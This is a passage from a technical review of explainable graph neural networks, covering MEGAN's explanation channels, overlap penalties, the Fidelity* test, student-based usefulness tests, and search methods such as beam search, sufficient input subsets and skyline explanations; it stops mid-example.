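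Other splits reflect real differences. In the solubility data, amine groups (NH₂) on carbon chains and on aromatic rings formed separate clusters. Teufel and Friederich attribute this to message passing, which mixes in information from a group's surroundings before the mask is applied. They consider the separation useful because a group's effect on a molecule can depend on what it is attached to.

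For mutagenicity, the clusters in one channel included known toxic groups such as azides and epoxides, while those in the other included groups that chemists have proposed as detoxifying. But haloalkenes, which are carbon chains with a double bond and a halogen atom, appeared as strong evidence in both channels. Teufel and Friederich suspect this happened because co-training assumes that evidence is additive, which is not entirely true for this task.

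The contrastive loss compares graphs within one channel. It does not reward the channels for differing from each other.

### Pushing masks apart

Instead of assigning roles, a training loss can penalise masks for being similar. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DIVE*, did this with several graph networks. Each network has a part that selects a subgraph, often called a rationale generator, and a classifier that sees only that subgraph. All m networks train together with the loss

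L = (1/m) Σᵢ L_pred(i) + λ × average of |Mᵢ ∩ Mⱼ| / |Mᵢ ∪ Mⱼ| over all pairs

Mᵢ is the set of edges that network i selects. If two masks have four edges each and share two, their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.5 throughout.

The masks were tested on graphs made of a base, such as a wheel, and a motif. Only the motif determines the label, but in the training data the base also predicts it well. With two networks and the overlap penalty, one network's mask reached an F1 score above 0.8 for finding the motif, while the other network relied on the base and its mask scored 0.1. Without the penalty, the score was around 0.5. In one version of the task, test accuracy was 92 percent with the penalty and 78 percent without it.

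The comparison also covers using several rationale generators without a penalty, which amounts to keeping only the first term of the loss. Removing the penalty lowered performance on all five datasets. However, the networks were not attention networks, and Sun and colleagues wanted accurate predictions on new kinds of graphs rather than several explanations. They kept only the network that did best on a validation set.

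Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020), in *RelEx*, push masks apart after the model has been trained. Their explainer finds masks one at a time and rewards each new mask for differing from the earlier ones:

J = L_pred + Ψ(M) − α Σₛ H(M, Mₛ)

Ψ is a sparsity penalty, H is the cross-entropy between two masks, and the sum covers all earlier masks Mₛ. The method was also tested on graphs, but the evidence for varied explanations is two pictures of molecules from MUTAG, and neither shows two separate reasons for the prediction. In one, the first mask shows a five-membered ring and the second shows the same ring plus a six-membered one. In the other, both masks show the same ring, and the second leaves out some noise.

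Orthogonality is another option. For two masks V₁ and V₂, the penalty could be their cosine similarity:

L_orth = (V₁ · V₂) / (‖V₁‖ ‖V₂‖)

Because mask values are never negative, this term is zero only when no node has a positive value in both masks, so it serves the same purpose as an overlap penalty. In the closest published test on molecular graphs, *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021) applies the idea to node representations instead of masks and adds a second term that makes the model use fewer representations. With both terms, many explainers produced better attributions on a benchmark, and chemists significantly preferred the resulting maps. These results show that such terms can improve a single explanation, but they don't show that the terms produce several.

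A disagreement term could act on the attention heads themselves, an idea that comes from machine translation. One version for heads k and l is

L_dis = −Σᵢⱼ |αᵢⱼ(k) − αᵢⱼ(l)|

where α is the attention weight of an edge. In MEGAN, the masks would be a better place to apply it, because softmax forces some attention weights to be equal in every head. Neither MEGAN nor DIVE includes a term of this kind.

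Unlike assigned roles, these penalties can reward a network for putting two motifs of the same polarity into different masks, which is useful for finding alternative explanations. But they do not give each mask a known meaning. They also discourage legitimate overlap, for example when the same atom raises a prediction in one way and lowers it in another.

### Different masks without different reasons

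A penalty on overlap can make masks differ even when the model's prediction depends on only one piece of evidence. Suppose that one motif determines the label in a problem with two equally common classes, and that λ is 0.5. If two DIVE networks both select the motif and assign a probability of 0.95 to the correct class, each has a prediction loss of 0.05. Their masks overlap completely, so the total loss is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. If the second network instead selects irrelevant edges and assigns each class a probability of 0.5, its prediction loss rises to 0.69, but the overlap falls to zero. The total is then just the average prediction loss, 0.37. Training therefore favours a second mask that contains only irrelevant edges.

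Channels may also split one reason into pieces. On the graphs with a base and a motif, Sun and colleagues often got the best results with three networks, although each graph has only two parts. Accuracy fell with a fourth network. They suggest that two of the networks can share the base, so that if the base is a wheel, one takes the rim and the other takes the edges at the hub.

With an overlap penalty, MEGAN could split one motif between two channels even more easily than DIVE. Each classifier in DIVE has to predict from its own subgraph, so half a motif may not be enough. MEGAN's final network receives all the channels together and could predict just as well with half of the motif in each. The two masks would then look like alternative explanations, although neither half is sufficient for the prediction. Each mask therefore has to be tested on its own, and one that fails should not count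 as another explanation, even if it differs from the rest.

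## Testing whether each channel affects the prediction as claimed

Co-training gives each channel a role, but the final network can still use the channel differently. Teufel and colleagues therefore recommend testing every trained MEGAN model with Fidelity*, which measures whether switching off each channel in turn moves the prediction in the expected direction.

### How Fidelity* works

A mask affects the prediction only through its channel's weighted sum of node vectors. Setting all the channel's node values to zero removes that sum but leaves the input graph, the node vectors and the other channels unchanged. This avoids the problem with setting an atom's features to zero, where the model may treat the zeros as ordinary values.

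Write y for the normal prediction and y₋ₖ for the prediction with channel k switched off. Then

Fidelity* = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ |y − y₋ₖ|

where sₖ is +1 if the prediction moves as expected and −1 if it does not. In regression, the prediction should rise without the negative channel and fall without the positive one. In classification, switching off the channel for a class should lower the probability of that class.

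Suppose a model predicts 1.0 for a molecule. Without the negative channel, the prediction rises to 2.5, and without the positive channel, it falls to 0.2. The changes are 1.5 and 0.8, both in the expected direction, so Fidelity* is (1.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.15. If changes of these sizes were both in the wrong direction, as after explanation flipping, Fidelity* would be −1.15.

The average can hide a channel that works the wrong way. In the earlier acetamide example, the channel sums were 1.07 and 3.24. If the last network subtracts the first from the second, both channels work as intended and Fidelity* is about 2.2. If it adds them, the supposedly negative channel raises the prediction. Its change then counts as −1.07 and the other channel's as +3.24, but the average is still positive, at about 1.1. Reporting the change for each channel separately would reveal the fault.

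Fidelity* is also unsuitable for alternative explanations. Suppose one channel contains motif A, the other contains motif B, and either motif is enough for an output of 0.95. Switching off either channel leaves the output at 0.95, so Fidelity* is zero. Yet two alternative explanations should behave this way, because each channel is sufficient without the other. Switching off both channels would lower the output to 0.05 and confirm that the model uses them. Fidelity* suits the complementary evidence that MEGAN's training aims for, where switching off either channel should change the output.

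### Results on synthetic graphs

Teufel and colleagues repeated the main test 25 times, using 5,000 RbMotifs graphs. Each graph's target is the sum of its motifs' contributions plus a small random value. They compared the masks with the known motifs using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen node or edge from a motif scores higher than one from outside. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the model predicts. "Supervised" means that training included the correct masks.

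| Method | Masks | R² | Node AUC | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GNES, modified, supervised | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MEGAN, no co-training | 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN, supervised | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MEGAN, co-trained | 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEGAN, supervised | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GNNExplainer's edge scores were barely better than chance. The co-trained model found most of the motifs and put them in the right channels without being trained on correct masks. Supervision raised both AUC values to 0.99. GNES improved less, even after Teufel and colleagues changed a step that discards negative evidence.

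The one-mask results are scored against all the motifs together, while the two-mask results are scored against the red and blue motifs separately. The rise in node AUC from 0.82 to 0.94 therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a second channel, especially since only the two-channel model used co-training. The explainers in the first two rows also explained a different network, a standard GATv2 model with slightly less accurate predictions, so some of their errors may reflect what that network had learned.

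The fidelity values for channels and single masks are not comparable either, because the measures differ. Fidelity* was 2.06 with co-training and 2.11 with supervision, so the channels generally changed the prediction in the intended direction. For single masks, Teufel and colleagues measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the highlighted parts, and subtracted the average change for random masks of the same size. GNNExplainer scored 0.78 on this measure. The supervised single-mask model scored only 0.53 although its masks were almost perfect, probably because removing a motif worth +2 together with one worth −2 leaves the prediction unchanged.

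In 2024, Teufel and Friederich trained the original MEGAN five more times on RbMotifs and reported a node AUC of 0.99 and an edge AUC of 0.95, up from 0.94 and 0.85. They describe the dataset as having 10,000 graphs instead of 5,000, which may explain some of the improvement. MEGAN2 had the same average AUC values. It also did well on BA2Motifs, with a node AUC of 0.96 and an edge AUC of 0.97. Each graph in that dataset has only one relevant motif, either a house or a five-node ring, so these scores are little evidence of whether MEGAN2 can separate several reasons.

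### Results on molecules and film reviews

Real datasets rarely have known correct masks, so the evidence from them is weaker. Teufel and colleagues trained a two-channel MEGAN to predict water solubility on AqSolDB, a set of about 10,000 molecules. The model's R² was 0.93, equal to that of a GATv2 network explained by GNNExplainer and an earlier published model, so producing two masks did not make the predictions less accurate.

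In the paper's examples, the negative channel highlights large carbon structures and the positive channel mostly highlights nitrogen and oxygen groups, as chemists would expect. GNNExplainer's masks show no clear pattern. Fidelity* averaged 2.50, but the size of the effect varied widely (standard deviation 2.29). GNNExplainer scored 1.26 on the single-mask measure, so the two scores can't be fairly compared.

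The film review classification task used 2,000 texts from IMDB. Each word was a node with links to its four closest neighbours, and the two channels represented negative and positive reviews. MEGAN highlighted "bad" as negative evidence and "breathtaking" and "best" as positive evidence. But it also highlighted "criminal" as negative and "director" as positive, and it could not reliably recognise negation or sarcasm. Its F1 score was about 0.85, compared with about 0.92 for the best text models at the time. Teufel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older word vectors they used as input.

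The last dataset covers a property about which chemists have little intuition, the energy gap between two excited states of a molecule. Organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) can use a process called delayed fluorescence, which depends on this gap. The dataset contains about half a million molecules from a computer screening project. MEGAN predicted the gap with an R² of about 0.90, and its Fidelity* was positive.

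The masks reproduced one known relationship, that triphenylamine bridges lower the energy gap. They also agreed with two hypotheses from an earlier decision-tree study, which linked conjugated bridges to larger gaps and carbonyl groups to smaller ones. Teufel and colleagues then proposed, but did not test, two new hypotheses, that silane groups and phosphine oxides increase the gap. A positive Fidelity* cannot confirm these because it measures how the model uses its channels, not the chemistry. A more direct test would compare the energy gaps of otherwise similar molecules with and without each group.

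### A prediction confirmed in the laboratory

*Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI* tests one of MEGAN's predictions in the laboratory. Some small molecules clump together in solution and produce false hits in drug screening. The researchers trained a two-channel model on about 189,000 molecules, of which 12,338 were known to aggregate. The model classified 82 percent of a balanced test set correctly, compared with 73 percent for the earlier model ChemAgg.

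MEGAN correctly classified 39 of 58 drugs from other studies (67 percent), while ChemAgg correctly classified half. MEGAN identified only 15 of the 30 drugs that aggregate, so its results on the first test set overstate how well it would do on new kinds of molecules.

The researchers also looked for small changes to a molecule that would reverse the model's prediction. The model predicted that clioquinol, a known aggregator, would no longer aggregate if a methyl group were attached to its oxygen. They made this compound and, using light scattering, found no aggregation at the concentrations tested. This result confirms one prediction but does not test the masks, because the search for modified molecules used the model's predictions.

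Calculations on 12 pyridine compounds provide some support for the masks. Pairs of molecules attracted each other more strongly in the four compounds that the model classified as aggregators than in the other eight. In those four, the masks highlighted the atoms that formed the hydrogen bonds between the molecules. However, nobody had measured whether any of the 12 compounds aggregate.

### What switching off a channel can miss

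Another example from the same study shows how a mask can mislead. Two azacarbazoles, a type of ring compound, differ only by a single methyl group. The one with this group aggregates and the other does not, and MEGAN classifies both correctly. Its mask for the first compound gives the methyl group little importance, and the researchers conclude that the group does not significantly influence the prediction. But the group must be responsible for the change in the prediction, because nothing else differs between the two inputs.

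The masks differ in the ring system the two compounds share. Message passing can explain this, because the methyl group changes the vectors of nearby ring atoms. The model can then base its prediction on those vectors and highlight the ring atoms instead of the methyl group.

Fidelity* would not detect the problem. If the model collects information about the methyl group from the ring atoms, switching off the channel removes that information too. The prediction changes as expected, even though the mask leaves out the methyl group that influenced the prediction. A high Fidelity* therefore shows that the model uses the vectors at the highlighted nodes, but not that the information in them came from those nodes.

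Even with co-training, a channel could reach the right sum by highlighting the wrong atoms, because the mask values also depend on vectors that contain information from neighbouring nodes. MEGAN2's contrastive training does not prevent this, because it drops the nodes outside the mask only after message passing.

Switching off a whole channel also does not test each highlighted node separately. In the acetamide example, the oxygen contributes 1.72 and the nitrogen 1.16 to the positive channel's sum of 3.24. If the mask also highlighted an atom that contributed nothing, Fidelity* would be the same. MEGAN's design allows users to switch off the mask at one node at a time, which would identify such an atom. This would still test the node's vector and not the atom itself, and testing the atom requires changing the input graph.

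Fidelity* also does not test whether the evidence makes chemical sense. MEGAN2 treated haloalkenes as strong evidence for both mutagenicity classes, and their effect on the prediction can count as expected in both channels.

### Evidence from other self-explaining networks

Studies of other self-explaining graph networks suggest that these concerns are realistic. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested GISST, which selects a subgraph with an attention layer, and three networks that compare the input with learned examples. It did not test MEGAN. For each explanation, it also tested a random subgraph of the same size as a baseline for the fidelity scores.

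The results varied greatly between datasets. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, one version of the PIGNN network had a fidelity− of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for random subgraphs. A lower fidelity− is better, so its explanations were clearly more sufficient than chance. The same version classified every graph in BA2Motifs correctly, but its explanations had a fidelity+ of only 0.01, compared with 0.50 for random subgraphs, so removing them almost never affected the prediction. On BBBP, GISST did slightly worse than random subgraphs on both measures, although its fidelity− varied widely between runs.

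*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso et al., 2026) describes a more extreme failure. In its example, a network predicts whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The part of the network that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to recognise the colour of the highlighted node, so all the predictions can be correct even though the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

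A removal test does not detect this, because removing the highlighted node also removes the answer from the classifier's input. The output changes, so the node appears to be necessary. Fidelity* has the same problem, since switching off a channel can remove an answer that the network computed from other parts of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five types of self-explaining network can reach the best possible accuracy with such explanations. Their theorem does not cover MEGAN, whose masks take intermediate values and whose training includes a separate loss for the masks.

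They also looked for the failure in networks trained in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. Their proposed test keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any addition changes the predicted class. This approximately checks the guarantee that prime implicants provide. The table compares their test with the usual fidelity− test, which keeps only the explanation. GSAT and SMGNN are self-explaining networks, and the digits are images converted to graphs.

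| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by the new test | Rejected by fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% |

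For the digits, GSAT highlighted the digit, while SMGNN often highlighted background pixels. On MUTAG, both networks tended to highlight individual atoms that reveal little about the class, instead of chemical groups. The failure therefore occurs in some cases but not all, and accuracy alone is not enough to detect it.

The new test has limitations too. It can reject a faithful explanation if adding back only part of the graph creates an input unlike the training data. It also accepts explanations that are too large. For example, GSAT got a perfect score on a set of film review sentences because it highlighted every word.

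The test would need some changes before it could be applied to MEGAN. A channel with evidence against a prediction should not be sufficient for that prediction, so it makes no sense to test it the same way as the channel with evidence in favour. One option is to keep a channel's highlighted nodes, vary the rest of the graph, and check whether switching off the channel still has about the same effect. In the azacarbazole example, removing the methyl group would be one such variation.

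Self-explaining networks can also give a different mask when run again on their own explanation, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* discusses.

### Can the masks teach another network?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone learn the task. In *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) used neural networks as the learners. They trained two identical MEGAN models, called students, from the same starting values. One learned only from the labels, and the other also learned to reproduce a set of explanations. They then compared the two students' predictions on new graphs and took the median difference over 25 repetitions.

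They first tried this on synthetic graphs with known motifs. With 100 training graphs, correct masks raised the student's accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points. With 500 training graphs, both students were almost perfect and the benefit disappeared. Random masks had almost no effect, but masks that consistently highlighted irrelevant motifs made the student worse. The method can therefore detect some harmful explanations if the task is hard enough for the student to need help.

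For mutagenicity, they selected molecules so that all the mutagenic ones had a benzene ring with a nitro group and none of the others did. This gave them a known correct explanation. Each student trained on only ten molecules.

| Source of the masks | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 13 points |
| MEGAN | 12 points |
| GNNExplainer | 9 points |
| Gradients | 7 points |
| Random | 1 point, not significant |

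MEGAN's masks were almost as useful as the correct ones. But the selection made the task much simpler than ordinary mutagenicity prediction, because a single group determined the class.

The solubility test is more informative because it includes a simple chemical rule for comparison. The rule puts all carbon atoms in the negative mask and all nitrogen and oxygen atoms in the positive one. With 300 training molecules, MEGAN's masks reduced the student's mean squared error by a median of 0.23. The rule's masks reduced it by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. MEGAN's masks therefore contained useful information beyond the split between carbon and nitrogen or oxygen that makes their pictures look convincing.

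This does not necessarily mean the masks were faithful. The model that produced them had trained on about 9,000 molecules, and co-training makes the sum of its mask values follow the solubility. Learning these values could give a student extra information about solubility even if some were on the wrong atoms. The rule's masks mark every carbon equally and contain no such information about amounts. The students were also MEGAN models, and Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that MEGAN's explanations may be especially easy for other MEGAN models to learn.

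The students did not receive explanations during the final test. This avoids a known problem with this kind of study, which is that an explanation can give away the answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) demonstrates this with language models that use explanations to predict another model's output. In its anonymised tests, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class did better than every real explanation method.

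Teufel and colleagues suggested repeating their comparison with explanations from other sources, such as human experts. For solubility, they had used only MEGAN because they knew of no other method that produced two masks for a single predicted number. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) presents a possible alternative, APEX, which gives each node a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. Separating the contributions by sign would produce two masks, although the paper's examples are classification tasks. Testing students with a different architecture would also help show whether the benefit comes from the explanations or from the match between teacher and student.

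## Finding alternative subgraphs and choosing a varied few

Only networks built for the purpose have explanation channels. For a model already in use, the other option is to search for alternative subgraphs. A search runs the trained model on many parts of the input graph, keeps those that give the same prediction, and selects a few to show the reader. It can miss an alternative if it never tries that part of the graph or if the selection rule drops it. Most of the evidence on these search methods comes from models without attention, but the methods need only a model's outputs, so they also apply to attention networks.

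### Growing several subgraphs at once

Beam search builds subgraphs one node at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses it in GraphExp, a method for explaining belief propagation. In this older algorithm, neighbouring nodes exchange messages by fixed rules, without learned layers, until each node has a stable probability for every class.

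GraphExp starts with the node whose prediction it has to explain. At each step it tries adding every neighbouring node, reruns belief propagation on each enlarged subgraph, and compares the resulting class probabilities q with the probabilities p from the whole graph:

d(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The k subgraphs with the smallest distances go on to the next step. In the main experiments, k was 1 or 3 and the search stopped at five nodes.

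Such a search can miss evidence that matters only in combination. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the target node X has two neighbours, Y and Z, that favour opposite classes. With their numbers, the probability of the first class is 0.50 for X alone, 0.79 with Y, 0.11 with Z and 0.32 with both. The distance from the full result is 0.14 for X alone, 1.00 with Y and 0.28 with Z. Adding either neighbour alone increases the distance, but adding both reduces it to zero. In a larger graph, irrelevant neighbours that leave the distance at 0.14 would rank above Y and Z and could push both out of the beam.

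The surviving subgraphs also tend to resemble one another, because they often grow from the same smaller subgraph. Chen and colleagues' results suggest a lot of overlap, although they present beam search as a way to find diverse explanations. For each target, they merged the three final subgraphs, which had up to five nodes each. The merged subgraphs averaged between 5.6 and 7.9 nodes across ten networks, whereas three five-node subgraphs with only the target in common would have 13 nodes in total.

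For one target, the search time is proportional to k Σₜ nₜt², where nₜ is the number of possible additions at step t and t² reflects the time belief propagation takes on a small subgraph. With a graph attention network, testing each possible addition would take one run of the network. A search with a beam of 3, a limit of five nodes and ten possible additions per subgraph would take about 100 runs. Even with k = 1, GraphExp took about 192 hours on one processor core to explain the reviews in a network of about 874,000 nodes. Discarding up to 99 percent of the less promising additions made the search at most 1.7 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

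GraphExp attaches each new node by a single edge, so its explanations never contain a cycle. This avoids circular reasoning in belief propagation but would prevent GraphExp from showing a carbon ring. Beam search, which structured attention graphs use to explain image classifiers, does not have this restriction.

### Blocking an explanation and searching again

A more direct way to find a different explanation is to remove the first one from the input and repeat the search. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed such a method, sufficient input subsets, in *What made you do this?* and tested it on text, DNA and images. It was not designed for graphs, but it works with any input that has separate features, and the bonds of a molecule can serve as those features.

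The method first removes the bond whose loss lowers the output least, then the next, until no bonds remain. It then adds bonds back in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen threshold. The restored bonds are the first explanation. The method removes them from the molecule and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when the output from all the remaining bonds together no longer reaches the threshold.

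In the earlier molecule with 20 bonds, either motif A or motif B is enough for an output of 0.95. If the threshold is 0.9 and each motif has three bonds, the first search tries 20 removals, then 19, and so on, for 210 runs in total. It can break one motif without lowering the output, but not both, so it ends with one intact. A second search over the other 17 bonds takes 153 runs and finds the other motif. The remaining 14 bonds give an output of only 0.05, so the method stops. The two searches take 363 runs, apart from a few checks against the threshold, whereas trying every set of bonds would take about a million. In general, finding k explanations among p features takes on the order of p²k runs.

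The result also distinguishes rules with the same Shapley values. If either motif is enough, the method returns two explanations, and if both are necessary, it returns one containing both. Carter and colleagues prove this for general "or" and "and" functions. If each motif adds a fixed amount, the motifs form one explanation at a threshold of 0.9 and two at 0.5.

Blocking cannot find explanations that overlap. In the example where any three of six motifs are enough, it returns two sets of three and misses the other 18 combinations. Carter and colleagues accept this limitation because it keeps the search computationally manageable and the list short.

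Opposing evidence can also end the search too early. In the earlier example with contributions of +3, −2 and +1, the method finds the +3 part first. The other two parts total −1, so the search stops, even though the +1 part alone is sufficient. Carter and colleagues guarantee that the leftover features together are not sufficient, but a smaller set of them still could be.

If an input with no real information already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing. This is reasonable for a class that the model predicts by default, since no particular part of the input is responsible. Carter and colleagues represent missing features with average values because zeros affected the predictions more.

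For large inputs, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses gradients to choose many pixels to remove at once. The resulting explanations are still sufficient but may be larger than those from the full search.

### Listing every minimal explanation

Enumeration avoids the gaps left by beam search and blocking, but it takes much more computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation needed for a strict kind of sufficiency, similar to that of prime implicants, in which the prediction must stay the same whatever values the features outside the explanation take within a given range. A program can find one minimal explanation by going through the features once and dropping each one that isn't needed for sufficiency. This takes one check per feature, but each check is an NP-hard problem,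 meaning that no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Finding the smallest explanation can require exponentially many checks.

Going through the features in a different order can produce a different minimal explanation. With random orders, finding all 20 explanations for the 3-of-6 rule would take about 72 passes on average, and finding all 184,756 for the 10-of-20 rule would take about 2.3 million. This method also can't detect when the list is complete.

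Bassan and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for neural additive models, which apply a separate small network to each feature and add up the results. The algorithm does not carry over to graph attention networks, where message passing mixes the features.

Enumeration is more practical when the explanations are very small. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced MOExp in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*. It lists connected subgraphs around a target node. Each subgraph can have at most four nodes, all within two edges of the target, and no cycles. The number of subgraphs can still grow exponentially in dense graphs, but on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer the search averaged no more than three seconds per node. These limits exclude larger motifs and, as in GraphExp, rings.

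MOExp gives each subgraph two scores. Simulatability measures how closely the subgraph reproduces the original class probabilities, using the same distance as GraphExp. Counterfactual relevance is the change in simulatability when part of the subgraph is removed, divided by the size of that part.

The second score differs from necessity because MOExp removes the part from the explanation instead of from the whole graph. In the A-or-B molecule, breaking motif A when it stands alone lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.05, so A would get a high score even though B makes it redundant.

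### Coverage or least overlap

A search may find more explanations than a reader has time for. Suppose it returns four sufficient sets of nodes, {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5}, {7,8} and {4,5,6,10}, and there is room for two. One rule is to choose the pair that covers the most distinct nodes, and another is to choose the pair with the fewest nodes in common.

| Pair | Nodes covered | Nodes in common |
|---|---|---|
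| {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,5} | 5 | 3 |
| {1,2,3,4} and {7,8} | 6 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} and {4,5,6,10} | 7 | 1 |
| {1,2,3,5} and {7,8} | 6 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,5} and {4,5,6,10} | 7 | 1 |
| {7,8} and {4,5,6,10} | 6 | 0 |

Maximising coverage selects {4,5,6,10} with either of the first two sets. It leaves out {7,8}, the shortest explanation, because a small set adds few nodes. Minimising overlap leaves a tie between the three pairs that include {7,8}, which another rule must break. Blocking would exclude some sets during the search. If the search found {1,2,3,4} first, it could then find only {7,8}, because the other two sets share nodes with {1,2,3,4}.

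With many candidates, comparing every possible selection takes too long. A greedy algorithm adds the set with the largest gain at each step. After {1,2,3,4}, the set {4,5,6,10} adds three new nodes, {7,8} adds two and {1,2,3,5} adds one, so the algorithm picks {4,5,6,10} and also reaches the maximum of seven nodes.

Greedy selection works well for coverage because the gain from adding a set never increases as the selection grows. For example, {1,2,3,5} adds four nodes to an empty selection, one node after {1,2,3,4}, and none once {4,5,6,10} is also there. A score with this property is called submodular. Norouzi-Fard, Tarnawski and colleagues recount in *Beyond 1/2-Approximation for Submodular Maximization on Massive Data Streams* (2018) that if a submodular score also never falls as the selection grows, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible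 score.

### Skyline explanations

Coverage and overlap do not measure how good each explanation is. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) selects explanations by several quality measures at once, such as fidelity+, fidelity− and conciseness (the paper's term for sparsity). One subgraph dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The skyline is the set of subgraphs that no other subgraph dominates.

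The table applies this rule to the A-or-B molecule, now with three bonds in A and four in B. A motif counts as broken if any of its bonds is missing. Qiu and colleagues also require subgraphs to be connected, which the example ignores. Higher fidelity+, lower fidelity− and higher sparsity are better.

| Subgraph | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity | On the skyline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | Yes |
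| B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | No |
| A and one bond of B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.65 | No |
| One bond of each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

A dominates B because both are sufficient and A is smaller. The full skyline has 17 subgraphs, which are A itself, A with any one of B's four bonds, and the 12 pairs with one bond from each motif. None of them contains all of B, so the reader would not learn that B is sufficient by itself. If the motifs were the same size, neither would dominate the other and both would appear.

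A subgraph can also be in the skyline without being sufficient. Qiu and colleagues accept a subgraph if it gives the same predicted class when kept alone or if removing it changes the class. The pairs of bonds in the last row meet only the second condition. A skyline can therefore mix sufficient explanations with necessary sets, and readers need to know which kind each subgraph is.

The paper's formal definition of the skyline wrongly requires every member to dominate every subgraph left out, when each of those subgraphs needs only one member to dominate it. The paper also mistakenly lists conciseness as a measure to minimise, although its formula gives higher values to smaller subgraphs.

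Because a skyline can contain many subgraphs, users set a limit k on how many to select. The algorithm then looks for up to k skyline members that together dominate as many other subgraphs as possible. Suppose three members dominate 40, 30 and 10 subgraphs. The first two share 25 of these, and the third shares none with either. With k = 2, the best choice is the first and third, which together dominate 50 subgraphs, while the first and second dominate 45. This is again a coverage score, but it counts dominated subgraphs instead of nodes.

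### Peeling edges from the outside in

In a network with L layers, a search for explanations of one node's prediction can ignore everything more than L edges from that node. Qiu and colleagues start with the neighbourhood within that distance and remove edges from its outermost ring first, a strategy they call onion peeling.

In a two-layer example, three edges lie in the outer ring. The algorithm creates three candidates by removing each edge separately, then continues from the most promising one by removing each of the other two edges. After finishing the outer ring, it moves inwards. It checks whether each candidate qualifies as an explanation by running the network once on that subgraph and once on the rest of the graph. It tends to remove the edges whose removal lowers the average of the quality measures least.

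The search saves time by leaving most subgraphs untested. With 20 edges in the neighbourhood, a single path of removals tests at most 210 of about a million subgraphs. Qiu and colleagues prove that their selection dominates at least a quarter as many subgraphs as the best selection of size k, allowing a small tolerance when comparing scores. But the guarantee covers only the subgraphs the search has tested, so alternative explanations among the rest do not count towards it.

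The direction of the search affects the result too. A second version starts from the target node and adds edges outwards. In one example, this version first found small subgraphs that preserved the prediction, while peeling first found larger ones whose removal changed the prediction. Both versions need a target node, so predictions about whole molecules would require a different order of removal.

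### The diversity score and its proof

Skyline subgraphs can still be very similar. Qiu and colleagues therefore offer another version, DSX, which scores a selection by the share of the neighbourhood's nodes that it covers and by the distances between its subgraphs:

score = w × coverage + (1 − w) × sum of distances over all pairs

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A method such as Node2Vec turns each subgraph into a vector, called its embedding. The distance between two subgraphs is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

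In a ten-node neighbourhood, {1,2,3,4} and {4,5,6,10} have a combined coverage of 0.7, while {1,2,3,4} and {7,8} have 0.6. Suppose the distances are 0.3 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. With w = 0.5, the scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so the disjoint pair scores higher. With w = 0.9, they are 0.66 and 0.59, so the pair with more coverage scores higher.

The balance between coverage and distance also shifts with the number of explanations. Coverage cannot exceed 1, but ten subgraphs form 45 pairs, whose distances add up to 13.5 if they average 0.3. Coverage then hardly matters unless w is close to 1.

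Qiu and colleagues state that DSX achieves almost half of the best possible score. Their proof relies on Sieve-Streaming, an algorithm that chooses from items arriving one at a time and has this guarantee for submodular scores. They argue that the sum of distances is submodular because each distance is non-negative and bounded. This step is wrong because a new subgraph adds its distance to every subgraph already selected, so its gain tends to grow with the selection.

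For example, suppose each new subgraph adds 0.2 to coverage and has a distance of 0.5 from every other. With w = 0.5, the gains are:

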